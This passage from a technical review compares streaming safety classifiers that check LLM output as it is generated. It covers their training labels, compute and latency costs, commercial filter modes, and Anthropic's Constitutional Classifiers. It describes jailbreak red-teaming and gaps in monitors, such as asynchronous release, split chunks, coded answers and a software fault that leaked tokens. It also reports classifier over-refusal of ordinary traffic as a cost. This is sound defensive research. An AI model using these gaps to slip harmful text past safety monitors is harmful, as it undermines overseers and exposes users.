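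A likely reason is that StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model that is about to refuse may first restate the request and consider what fulfilling it would involve, and those sentences can look harmful until the refusal appears. *FreoStream* (2026) gives a more general explanation, that streaming detectors block harmless text on sensitive subjects because they lack the later tokens.

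Training on whole responses can also make a detector slow to react. *Kelp* (2025) argues that training on the final label alone teaches a detector to be right only at the end, which encourages late flags and unstable scores along the way. *SentGuard* provides some evidence of the delay. A version trained only on complete responses detected 61% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest within two sentences, compared with 89% when prefixes were added to the training.

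The improvement could still come from a lower threshold. The paper argues against this because the gains persist at later sentences, but a lower threshold would raise detection there too. The improvement is probably real, because the final version flags only 4.5% of safe responses on that test set. However, the comparison doesn't include the false positive rate of the version trained without prefixes.

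### The pilot study of 2024

Xie and colleagues ran a pilot study on partial responses, and its results look far more encouraging. They randomly chose 50 unsafe outputs, which included false answers and toxic texts written by the first LLaMA model and programs written by CodeLLaMA that failed their tests. They cut each output off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three people judged whether each partial output was safe, unsafe or impossible to decide.

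From the first 25% of each text, human checkers identified about 88% of the false answers and 71% of the toxic texts. Automatic judges also did well. GPT-judge, a model trained to recognise false answers, caught 64% of the false answers, and Perspective caught 78% of the toxic texts. In one example, a user asks how the position of the Sun at birth affects personality. The first quarter of the answer already makes the false claim that it has a major impact, so judging the text so far is enough.

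With code, by contrast, the checkers could not decide on 92% of the programs when they were 25% complete, and still 85% when they were 75% complete. An unfinished function can't be run against its tests, and the missing lines may determine whether it works.

Every output in the study was unsafe, so the study did not measure false alarms. A checker who called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The outputs were also cut at points that depended on their full length, which an operator doesn't know during generation. A real check would have to run repeatedly, and each run could raise a false alarm.

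The pilot study therefore doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. Their 7B detector also caught nearly all harmful responses from prefixes, but it did poorly on safe responses, which the pilot study left out. The pilot study is harder to reconcile with their claim that detectors are mostly "only suited" to finished text, because two ordinary detectors caught most of the unsafe text from its first quarter. The claim is easier to defend if a suitable detector must also avoid flagging safe responses.

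### Labels for unfinished responses

The natural fix is to train detectors on prefixes, but then every prefix needs a label, and most datasets, like Llama Guard's, have only one label per response.

The simplest solution is to copy the label of the response to all its prefixes. *Predict, Don't React* objects that this marks words like "I", "The" and "This" as harmful whenever they open a harmful response. But each copied label is in effect an estimate of V from a single rollout, and a detector learns from many of them together. If 1,000 training responses begin with "The" and 440 of them are harmful, the standard training objective pushes the score for "The" towards 0.44, which is its future risk within the training data.

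Training data contains much more harm than ordinary traffic, so an estimate of 0.44 is far too high if only 1 in 1,000 of the operator's responses that begin with "The" is harmful. Nearly all longer prefixes occur only once, so the detector gets a single 0 or 1 for each and may memorise it instead of learning the risk. Averaging several rollouts per prefix reduces this noise but takes much more computation.

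Developers can instead mark the onset, the point at which the response becomes harmful, and label prefixes that end before it safe and longer ones unsafe. This trains the detector to recognise harm already in the text rather than predict future harm, and the labelling requires finer judgement. In one FineHarm example, a user asks how to hack into someone's email. The model first condemns hacking, then says it will give some steps for information, and then lists them. One annotator might put the onset at the announcement and another at the first usable step. For their first training set, Lenin and colleagues had language-model judges quote the earliest harmful passage, and they left out responses on which two judges disagreed. For a later set, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew the exact onset.

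Li and colleagues labelled individual words and compared three ways of doing it:

- They compared each word's probability under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, and marked words with a large difference. A monitor trained on these labels reached a macro F1 of 89.92.
- They asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words. This gave 92.76.
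- They had a language model pick out the harmful sentences, and then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in them. This gave 97.91.

The last method, which they adopted, labels 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words as harmful in harmful responses to harmful prompts. Copying the response label to each word would therefore mislabel two thirds of the words. However, the F1 scores measure only whether the monitor classifies whole responses correctly, so they can't show that the labels mark the right words. Word labels also differ from prefix labels, because a harmless "the" in the middle of the hacking steps is still part of a prefix that is already harmful.

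The same uncertainty affects tests of timing. One benchmark in *Predict, Don't React* marks the onset only to the nearest sentence, and these sentences usually begin with neutral words. The paper therefore counts a stop as on time if it comes before the end of the marked sentence. In 91% of the examples, the marked sentence is the first in the response.

In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm. A detector trained on such data can label almost every token correctly without reading the response, by judging whether the prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer.

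Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, one safely and the other with harm that began partway through. The detector flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. If it had been judging the text of the responses, ordinary errors would sometimes have led it to do so, so it was probably relying mostly on the prompt, which both responses shared. On the harmful responses, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

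An early flag can therefore mean that a detector has recognised a harmful request, not a harmful answer. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked where the harm began in 300 responses whose harmful parts were easy to locate. Two monitors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the one from Li and colleagues, tended to fire before that point. *NExT-Guard* treats these flags as premature, but a monitor that forecasts risk should sometimes fire before harm appears. The timing of flags on harmful responses can't distinguish a good forecast from a guess based on the prompt. Telling them apart requires safe responses to the same prompts, as in the HaloGuard pairs.

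Even training on paired responses can give misleading results. In an early attempt to remove the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues trained a detector on new pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Different models had written the safe and unsafe responses in the new training pairs, and the researchers suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise the models' writing styles.

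## Cost, delay and access to the model

Even a detector that judges unfinished text accurately uses computing power every time it runs, while the user waits or reads. How serious these problems are depends on the detector's architecture, how the application delivers text, and who runs the model.

### The compute for repeated checks

Take a prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 500. A detector that checks only the finished response processes 700 tokens. If the operator instead runs the same detector from scratch after every new token, it processes 201 tokens the first time, 202 the second time and 700 the last time:

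201 + 202 + … + 700 = 225,250.

That is about 320 times the work of a single pass. Checking only at the end of each sentence, assuming 25 sentences of 20 tokens each, would lower the total to 11,500, or about 16 passes.

Most of this work is repetition, which some detectors can avoid. In a causal model, such as Llama or Qwen, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. A new token leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged, so the detector can cache its intermediate results and process only the new token. The total for the whole response is then about 700 again.

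Bidirectional encoders, such as ModernBERT, can't reuse stored results in this way, because each new token changes the vectors for earlier ones. Their vector for "shoot" changes when the next words turn out to be "a film". The encoder therefore has to process the whole text again after every new token, which can cancel out the advantage of a small model. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. To check one finished response, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters needs about an eighteenth of the compute of a 7-billion-parameter causal detector. If both check after every token, the encoder needs about 18 times as much compute as the larger model with its cache.

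Processing 700 tokens one at a time is still slower than processing them together after generation, because the hardware loads the detector's weights from memory for every token instead of once for all 700. An operator with many users can reduce the difference by processing their streams in batches.

A detector that writes its verdict has to process more tokens at each check, even with a cache. Llama Guard's template puts the required output format after the conversation, so the cache covers everything up to the end of the conversation, but the detector has to process the closing instruction and write "safe" or "unsafe" every time. If the instruction and verdict take 45 tokens, 500 checks add 22,500 tokens to the original 700. A detector that first writes 200 tokens of reasoning would write 100,000 tokens of reasoning to check a 500-token response at every token.

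The monitor in *Predict, Don't React* avoids this overhead with a small extra layer that turns the hidden state at each token into a score. The paper reports decision times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds for several streaming detectors. In the same tests, Llama 3 8B takes about 10 milliseconds to generate a token and Llama 3 70B about 100, so even the slowest of these detectors can keep up with either model.

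Rollouts are a different matter. Suppose an operator estimates future risk by sampling ten continuations after every token, and each continuation runs to the 500th token. The first ten rollouts have 499 tokens each, the next ten have 498, and so on:

10 × (499 + 498 + … + 0) = 1,247,500.

Sampling rollouts at every token would make the model generate about 2,500 times as much text as the user receives. Sampling only at the ends of the 25 sentences would still take 60,000 tokens. *Predict, Don't React* therefore uses rollouts only to make training data. Even training did not require labels at every token, since sampling at roughly every eighth position gave about the same accuracy as a much denser schedule.

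Stopping a response early saves some compute. *SentGuard* reports an average saving of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the test set. But most users never trigger a stop. If 1 response in 1,000 is unsafe, even a saving of 451 tokens averages less than half a token across all responses, so in ordinary traffic early stopping will not save as much compute as the detector uses.

### Holding text back or taking it back

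At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token response takes 10 seconds to generate. The provider has to decide what the user sees during that time. In the table below, the first 250 tokens are safe and the last 250 are harmful. Each check takes 0.1 seconds and runs while the model keeps generating, and the detector flags the first piece of text that contains any harmful tokens.

| Delivery | First text appears after | Tokens shown | Harmful tokens shown |
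|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold the whole response until the check is done | 10.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| Release checked chunks of 200 tokens | 4.1 s | 200 | 0 |
| Release checked chunks of 20 tokens | 0.5 s | 240 | 0 |
| Show text at once, check every 200 tokens | 0.02 s | 405 | 155 |
| Show text at once, check at the end | 0.02 s | 500 | 250 |

A safe response is complete after about 10 seconds in every row, so the choice mainly affects how soon the user can start reading.

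The provider can remove text that it has already shown. This may still protect a casual reader, because people read about four words per second, while the model in this example writes nearly 40. After 10 seconds, a user who started at the top has read about 40 of roughly 375 words and has not reached the harmful half. Removal comes too late when the harm is in the first sentence, as in the bleach answer.

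Withdrawing streamed text also comes too late if the user has already copied it or taken a screenshot, or if a program on the user's side has saved the stream. Someone seeking a recipe for a poison is the most likely to do this, so withdrawal protects better against accidental exposure than against deliberate misuse. The blog post *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends showing the user that a passage has been removed, but describes this as an improvement, not a fix.

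Checking a response in chunks adds little delay if the model keeps writing during each check and the checks are fast enough. *SentGuard* compares two ways to do this, using simulated responses of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and a detector that takes 36 milliseconds per call. If the model pauses after every chunk, the 16 calls add 576 milliseconds. If the model writes the next chunk during each check, only the last call adds delay, so the total is 36 milliseconds, the same as for one check at the end. This holds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model finishes each chunk before the detector has checked the previous one, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

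The simulation uses an average time per call, so it does not include slow network connections or queues at busy times. It also measures only when the response ends, not when it begins. At 50 tokens per second, the first ten-token chunk would appear after about 0.24 seconds instead of 0.02, a difference few users would notice.

### Streaming modes in commercial services

The large cloud companies let customers choose between these forms of delivery. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers models from several developers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for checking their output. The default, synchronous mode checks each piece of text before releasing it. The asynchronous mode releases text at once and checks it in the background, so when it finds a violation, it can block only the text that follows. It also can't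 mask personal information, since the user would already have seen it.

For Bedrock's agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. That is about 12 tokens of English, or a quarter of a second of output at 50 tokens per second. Short intervals make long outputs expensive to check. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the example of a 5,000-character function that needs 100 checks at the default interval and 5 at an interval of 1,000 characters. AWS meters each type of safeguard separately in units of up to 1,000 characters, and a shorter text still uses a full unit. With three safeguards, the same function would use 300 units at the default interval and 15 at the longer one.

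The post recommends the longer interval for code, but in synchronous mode a user would wait about 5 seconds for the first text. The post also exaggerates the load in its main example, where 15 programmers generate 1,500 checks per second. That rate would require all 15 functions to appear within one second. At 50 tokens per second, each programmer's session needs about four checks per second, or 60 in total.

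Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, offers a similar choice. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the default filter buffers text and checks it before releasing it. The asynchronous filter releases every token immediately, and Microsoft promises that it will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or about 5 seconds of generation. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the stop signal refers to nearly 1,000 characters that the service has already sent. Microsoft advises customers who choose this mode to redact such text in their own applications. It also warns that its copyright protection for customers may not cover material that the filter flags late.

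Microsoft has offered the asynchronous filter since at least November 2023, when it limited access to approved customers because the filter could let harmful passages through (Microsoft, 2023). All customers can now use it. Microsoft was therefore filtering text during generation five months before Xie and colleagues described detectors as mostly suited to finished responses. Cost and delay had not kept such checks out of commercial use, although this does not show that the filter judged partial text accurately.

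NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language models, has a riskier default. Once customers turn on streaming for output checks, the toolkit releases text before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the chunk size to 200 tokens, with 50 tokens from the previous chunk as context. A 500-token response therefore gets three checks, on 200, 250 and 150 tokens, for a total of 600. A detector that reread the response from the beginning at each check would process far more.

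The saving reduces the context available to each check. No check covers more than 250 tokens, so a detector could miss harm that depends on two passages further apart. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay but are more likely to split a violation. According to the post, checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe text from users, but text may already have reached them when the check fails. The first claim holds only if the customer turns off the release-first setting.

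NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, in which the first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. Streaming was faster because the test used the default setting, which shows text before checking it, not because it checked the text faster.

The basic settings of OpenAI's developer toolkit offer only two options. *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that holds the output until every check finishes, and a streaming mode that runs the checks alongside the output, so forbidden text "may briefly appear".

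Many companies reach these models through a gateway, a service that passes requests and responses between an application and several providers. Gateways differ even more in how they check streamed responses. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* collects a set number of tokens, such as 50, and sends them to Amazon's checks during streaming. Portkey forwards the whole stream to the user, then checks the full response and sends the verdict as an extra message. A MuleSoft policy uses the same Amazon checks but does not moderate streamed responses at all, so the 2024 description is still accurate for some products.

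### Which signals an outside company can use

All of these services can work from text alone, the only output that every hosted model returns. Some models also return token probabilities, but often only for the most likely tokens. Villani and colleagues, for example, had only the top 20 for OpenAI's models.

A partial list gives the log-probability of any token on it, but only a range for the entropy. Suppose the top 20 tokens have a combined probability of 0.97. If one other token has the remaining 0.03, it adds 0.11 to the entropy. If the 0.03 is spread evenly over the rest of a 128,000-token vocabulary, it adds 0.46. The outside company cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, and the difference of 0.35 is larger than the entropy of a token on which the model is nearly certain.

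Detectors built on hidden states need access to the model's internals and, as *Predict, Don't React* points out, depend on one architecture and one version of the model. A developer who updates the model can retrain its probes (small classifiers that work on hidden states) before the release. An outside company would need the new version's hidden states to do the same. A text detector keeps running after an update, although its threshold may need adjusting.

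A check also adds little computation for the developer, because it can use the logits and hidden states that the model has already computed. An outside company has to receive the text over a network and process it with a second model. If the text takes 25 milliseconds to arrive and the order to stop takes another 25, a model that writes 50 tokens per second will produce two or three more tokens before it stops, even if the check itself takes no time.

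The company that built a model can read its internal signals, so it has the best information for judging the model, while customers and independent auditors mostly have to rely on text. Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and read every internal signal.

### Where a check after generation is enough

Delay matters little when nobody is waiting for the text. A retailer that generates 100,000 product descriptions overnight can hold them all for checking until morning. It can also use slower methods, such as comparing ten versions of each description, if it is willing to pay for the compute. Audits of stored conversations have no deadline either, and an auditor measuring how often a model misbehaves needs verdicts on complete responses.

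Filtering training data is similar because the documents are finished before the filter runs, so the detector has all the context it had in training. False alarms also do less harm than in a chatbot, where wrongly blocking a response leaves a user without an answer. Wrongly removing one document from millions changes very little, unless the filter's mistakes all fall on the same subject.

Tool calls are a less obvious case, because a user may be waiting. A tool call is a structured request from the model for another program to do something, such as send an email or delete a file. The other program needs the complete request before it can act, so releasing it early has no benefit. At 50 tokens per second, a 60-token call takes 1.2 seconds to write, and a 0.1-second check adds little. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!* describes a new Amazon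 interface for this use, aimed at agents that may take dozens of steps for one request. Over 40 calls, 0.1-second checks would add 4 seconds in total.

Checking each call separately can miss harm that results from several calls together. Copying a customer list into a folder and later uploading that folder to a public website may each look routine. To catch this, the check must include the earlier calls as context, which adds text to process at every step.

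Code is also well suited to late checks. In Xie and colleagues' pilot study, people could not judge most of the unfinished programs, and an unfinished program does no damage until someone runs it. AWS recommends checking code when it is complete and again before the assistant saves it to a file or adds it to a shared project, much as programmers run automatic tests before they submit their work. AWS treats all earlier output as temporary, which is reasonable for text that stays inside the system. But many coding assistants show their code as they write it, and a programmer can copy it from the screen before any check has run.

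Even a check on finished code can lose context if the operator splits the file carelessly. The sample program in the AWS post checks each file in non-overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters. A 40-character password that starts at character 980 would be split between two pieces, so neither check would receive all of it. In a 5,000-character file, such a password, placed at random, has about a 3% chance of crossing a boundary. Overlapping the pieces by at least 39 characters would ensure that one of them contains the whole password.

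## Classifiers that check text while it is being generated

A classifier for streamed text has to give sensible scores to responses that break off mid-sentence, without reprocessing all the earlier text at each check. Since 2025, several laboratories have built classifiers for this purpose. These classifiers have similar architectures and differ mainly in what their developers train the score to predict.

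### A score at every token

Most of these systems start from a causal language model, which can cache its earlier results and process only the newest token. The developer adds a scoring head, a small layer that converts the hidden state h_t at each token into a harm score between 0 and 1 for the text so far:

s_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · h_t + b is 1.4 at a token, the score is 0.80. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters, a negligible addition to a model with billions.

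The hidden states come from the detector, not from the chat model it checks, so the detector needs only the streamed text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, also has a separate head that classifies the user's prompt before the chat model writes anything. Both heads label the text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and assign a category of harm.

Every token now needs a target score. Suppose the training data contains the unsafe answer "Go to the zoo and steal one". The table shows the targets under four approaches. The future-risk values are invented.

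| Target | Go | to | the | zoo | and | steal | one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label of the whole response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Onset of harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Future risk | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 |

The row for harmful words follows FineHarm's rule, under which every content word in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, including "zoo".

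### Predicting the label of the whole response

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's defence against universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that make a model answer almost any forbidden question in a given field. One classifier checks the user's input, and a second checks the output as it streams.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A model without safety training writes questions for each category and then answers them both harmfully and harmlessly. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. The team can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new data.

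The output classifier learns to predict the label of the full output, *y*, from every prefix. For an output of *T* tokens, the loss is

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), with BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The sum runs over all *T* prefixes, and p_t is the predicted probability, after *t* tokens, that the full output is harmful. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It acts as a regulariser that discourages overfitting to the labels.

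The simplest choice for p_t is the score s_t. Sharma and colleagues also use the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far, because in use the system ends the response once a score crosses the threshold, and a lower score later cannot undo that.

Suppose the classifier gives the tenth token of a safe 500-token response a score of 0.8 and every other token 0.1. If p_t is the score itself, the mistake adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss once. If p_t is the cumulative maximum, it stays at 0.8 from the tenth token to the last, and the same mistake adds 491 × 1.61, or about 790. Training with the cumulative maximum therefore strongly discourages brief false spikes, which would end the response in a streaming check but matter little when the classifier checks finished text.

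The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The cumulative maximum is better understood as a prediction of whether the system should ever have stopped the response than as an estimate of future risk. If a model restates a dangerous request and then declines it, the future risk drops at the refusal, but the cumulative maximum stays at its peak.

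Sharma and colleagues designed the output classifier in Constitutional Classifiers to check text token by token so that responses could be streamed. Months later, Li and colleagues listed Constitutional Classifiers among moderators that typically need the complete output and do not natively support streaming, which is wrong for the output classifier. Anthropic has not released the system, so other researchers can't test it against their own.

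The output classifier also reads only the output, so it can't judge a response by the user's request, a shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found in an early version of HaloGuard 2.0. But it could miss a harmful answer written in a code that the user and the model had agreed on, because the answer would look harmless by itself. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that set up such codes.

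### What the tests of Constitutional Classifiers measured

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got six of the ten answers in as much detail as the unguarded model gives, counting across all reports.

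This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and some of the version's resistance to attack presumably came from refusing so much.

The team then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only, with a longer list of permitted content. The guarded model refused more than 95% of 5,681 automated attacks of kinds absent from training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would see 3,800 more refusals daily, with a higher rate among people who ask about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's later version, Constitutional Classifiers++, also uses probes on the chat model's activations.

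The 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38 points therefore come from tests of different systems. The team chose the second system's thresholds to give high detection on the team's own collection of attacks, so the 95% may be slightly optimistic. A newer set of classifiers for the original four weapon types refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and resisted a sample of the participants' old attacks better than the early version did. But the participants had made those attacks against a different system, and attackers who could adapt to the new one might do better.

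The 95% figure is also for both classifiers together. On a sample of the human attacks, the chat model alone gave a harmful answer to about 14%. This figure is low because many participants had reworded the questions until they were no longer really asking for the forbidden information. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using the early version of both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so the streaming classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

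One report at first seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the outputs correctly, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. That is nearly 100 words, which can be enough for the essential part of a set of instructions. Testing the classifier on stored responses would not have revealed the fault.

### Finding the harmful words

Li and colleagues built FineHarm to train their streaming content monitor, which scores individual tokens for their contribution to harm. They collected 43,628 responses, some from the WildGuard data and some from a model without safety training. Labels for the second group came from a vote among Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard. A language model then labeled each sentence, and the team discarded about a third of the responses because their sentence labels disagreed with the label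 for the whole response. Many of these were probably borderline cases, so the remaining data is cleaner and easier to classify than real traffic.

The monitor has two scoring heads during training. One scores each token, and the other uses the hidden state of the last token to score the whole response. The loss combines three parts:

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_response + β × L_logic.

The first two are the usual classification losses for the two heads. The third rewards agreement between them. If c is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score, then

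L_logic = −log(1 − c + c × m).

If the response scores 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. When c is 0, the loss is 0 for any token scores, so it doesn't penalize high token scores in a response that the other head scores as safe. The token labels have to correct those scores.

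Without this third part, macro F1 fell from 97.91 to 92.53 for the monitor with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 97.45 to 96.13 for the one with 7 billion.

After training, the developer removes the response head and keeps the token head. The monitor stops a response once it has flagged *k* tokens, adjacent or not. It stopped harmful responses after an average of 18% of their text, and it stopped over 80% of them within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average a little over 400 words, so a user would typically have received about 75 words.

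Stopping early may be easier on FineHarm than elsewhere. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, 12,677 answer a harmful prompt, compared with 6,091 of its 16,245 safe ones. A classifier that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 37.5% of the safe ones, for a macro F1 of 78.3.

These numbers almost match the 98.4%, 36.8% and 78.6 of the 7-billion-parameter detector that Li and colleagues trained on complete responses and tested on prefixes. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the detector had become little more than a test for harmful requests.

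The streaming content monitor of the same size wrongly flags only 2.3% of safe responses, so it must be using the response as well. The first few words may be enough, because refusals often begin with an apology, while compliant responses often begin by introducing a list of steps. Telling these openings apart is much easier than noticing that a helpful answer has turned dangerous halfway through. FineHarm has only 160 harmful responses to harmless prompts.

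Li and colleagues also report that their monitor stops mainly at nouns and verbs, and they take this as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But the labels mark only content words as harmful, so a monitor that had learned only to recognize content words would also stop mainly at nouns and verbs.

### Finding where harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to detect where harm begins in a response. The Qwen team derived that point from the label of the whole response, so nobody had to mark it by hand. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests for each prefix of an unsafe or controversial response.

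For the first test, several language models continue the prefix, and the generative version of Qwen3Guard classifies the completed responses. The prefix passes if at least 85% of them are labelled unsafe or controversial. The team chose this cut-off because its results agreed well with human judgements in pilot experiments.

The second test is needed because models may produce harmful text even after a harmless opening. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, checks whether the prefix alone is already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both tests flag the prefix as unsafe. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and earlier tokens are labeled safe.

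For example, most continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must" might well be harmful, but the opening itself contains no instructions, so it should fail the second test and be labeled "safe". Although the team samples possible continuations to make the labels, it trains a detector of harm that is already in the text. The sampling mostly guards against mistakes by the judge.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team reports that it scores about two points of F1 lower than the generative version on average. The gap is slightly larger for the 8-billion-parameter model on English responses, where the streaming version scores 81.1 and the generative version 83.9 when each uses its better mode on every test set.

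To measure the detector's timing, the team had human annotators mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each response, and kept the 813 responses on which the annotators agreed. The detector's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of these. In a second set of 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the detector found the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

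StreamSafe, a test set in *SentGuard*, allows a comparison of the two versions of Qwen3Guard on partial text. Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flags 12.6% of safe responses at some point, compared with 45.4% for the generative version. Part of the difference arises because the streaming version flags text less readily, so it also catches fewer unsafe responses early on, with 36.9% caught within two sentences compared with 52.0% for the generative version. By the sixth sentence, the figures are 90.9% and 95.4%. The large drop in false alarms outweighs the loss of a few points in eventual detection, and it suggests that the accuracy problem of 2024 may not be permanent.

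### Forecasting future risk

StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React*, has the same kind of scoring head, but it learns to predict the average harm score of 16 rollouts from each prefix. At the last token, the response is complete, so the target is the response's label. The developers generated rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from those prompts.

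The developers tested replacing the average of the 16 scores with their maximum or minimum. With the maximum, one harmful rollout is enough to raise the target to 1. This monitor missed only 3.8% of unsafe responses in the timing test, but it wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe responses in XSTest, and its average F1 fell to 79.0. With the minimum, every rollout has to be harmful for the target to reach 1. That monitor missed 8.6% of unsafe responses and flagged another 9.0% late, but it wrongly flagged only 4.1% of the safe ones. The average gives results between these two and has the best F1.

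The next table compares StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. F1 is the mean over six sets of responses. The timing columns use the 813 unsafe responses from the Qwen team, and the last column gives the share of safe XSTest responses that each detector flags. All numbers are percentages.

| Detector | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | Safe flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), after generation | 83.6 | – | – | – | – |
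| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B) | 81.0 | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 80.4 | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard (Llama 3, 1B) | 80.2 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| StreamGuard (Llama 3, 8B) | 81.9 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard (Gemma 3, 1B) | 81.3 | 92.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard scores 1.5 points higher on F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream and misses 4.9% of unsafe responses, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. This closes nearly half of the gap between Qwen3Guard-Stream and the version of Qwen3Guard that reads finished responses. That version also scored StreamGuard's rollouts, so StreamGuard has probably learned some of its mistakes.

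StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is smaller than the comparison with the 8B model suggests. Qwen3Guard-Stream does better at 4 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and StreamGuard leads the 4B version by only 0.9 points of F1 and 1.4 points of missed responses. More than half of the F1 gain over the 8B model comes from a single test set, SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard-Stream is ahead on HarmBench. StreamGuard's training data also includes material from three of the six sources.

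It is unclear how much of the gain comes from forecasting, because the two systems have different base models and training data. *Predict, Don't React* includes ablations that vary how the rollout targets are made, but none that train the same model on onset labels or copied response labels. That experiment would be the fairest test of the paper's argument.

The timing test can't answer the question either. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 cases, so a monitor that checked only the first sentence could flag 91% on time, close to the best scores in the table. Only about 73 responses test whether a monitor detects harm that begins later. The test also contains no safe responses, so it can't measure false alarms. The XSTest column does measure them, and the two 8B models score almost the same there.

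Future-risk targets have the practical advantage of being tied to a piece of text instead of a token number. Models divide text into tokens differently, so an onset at the 30th token for one model may be at the 27th for another, or fall inside a token. *Predict, Don't React* reuses the same targets for Gemma and Qwen models. The Gemma version has 1 billion parameters and comes within 0.6 F1 points of the 8B Llama version. An operator who checks every token of every response would probably accept that difference to use a detector an eighth of the size.

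### How many flags should end a response

The streaming systems differ in how many tokens they must flag before making a decision. Constitutional Classifiers stop at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard require two flagged tokens in a row, and the streaming content monitor requires *k* flagged tokens in total.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the tokens in safe text, and its errors are independent. The table gives the chance that each rule ends a safe response. The last row assumes 20-token sentences and the same 0.5% error rate for each check.

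| Rule | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
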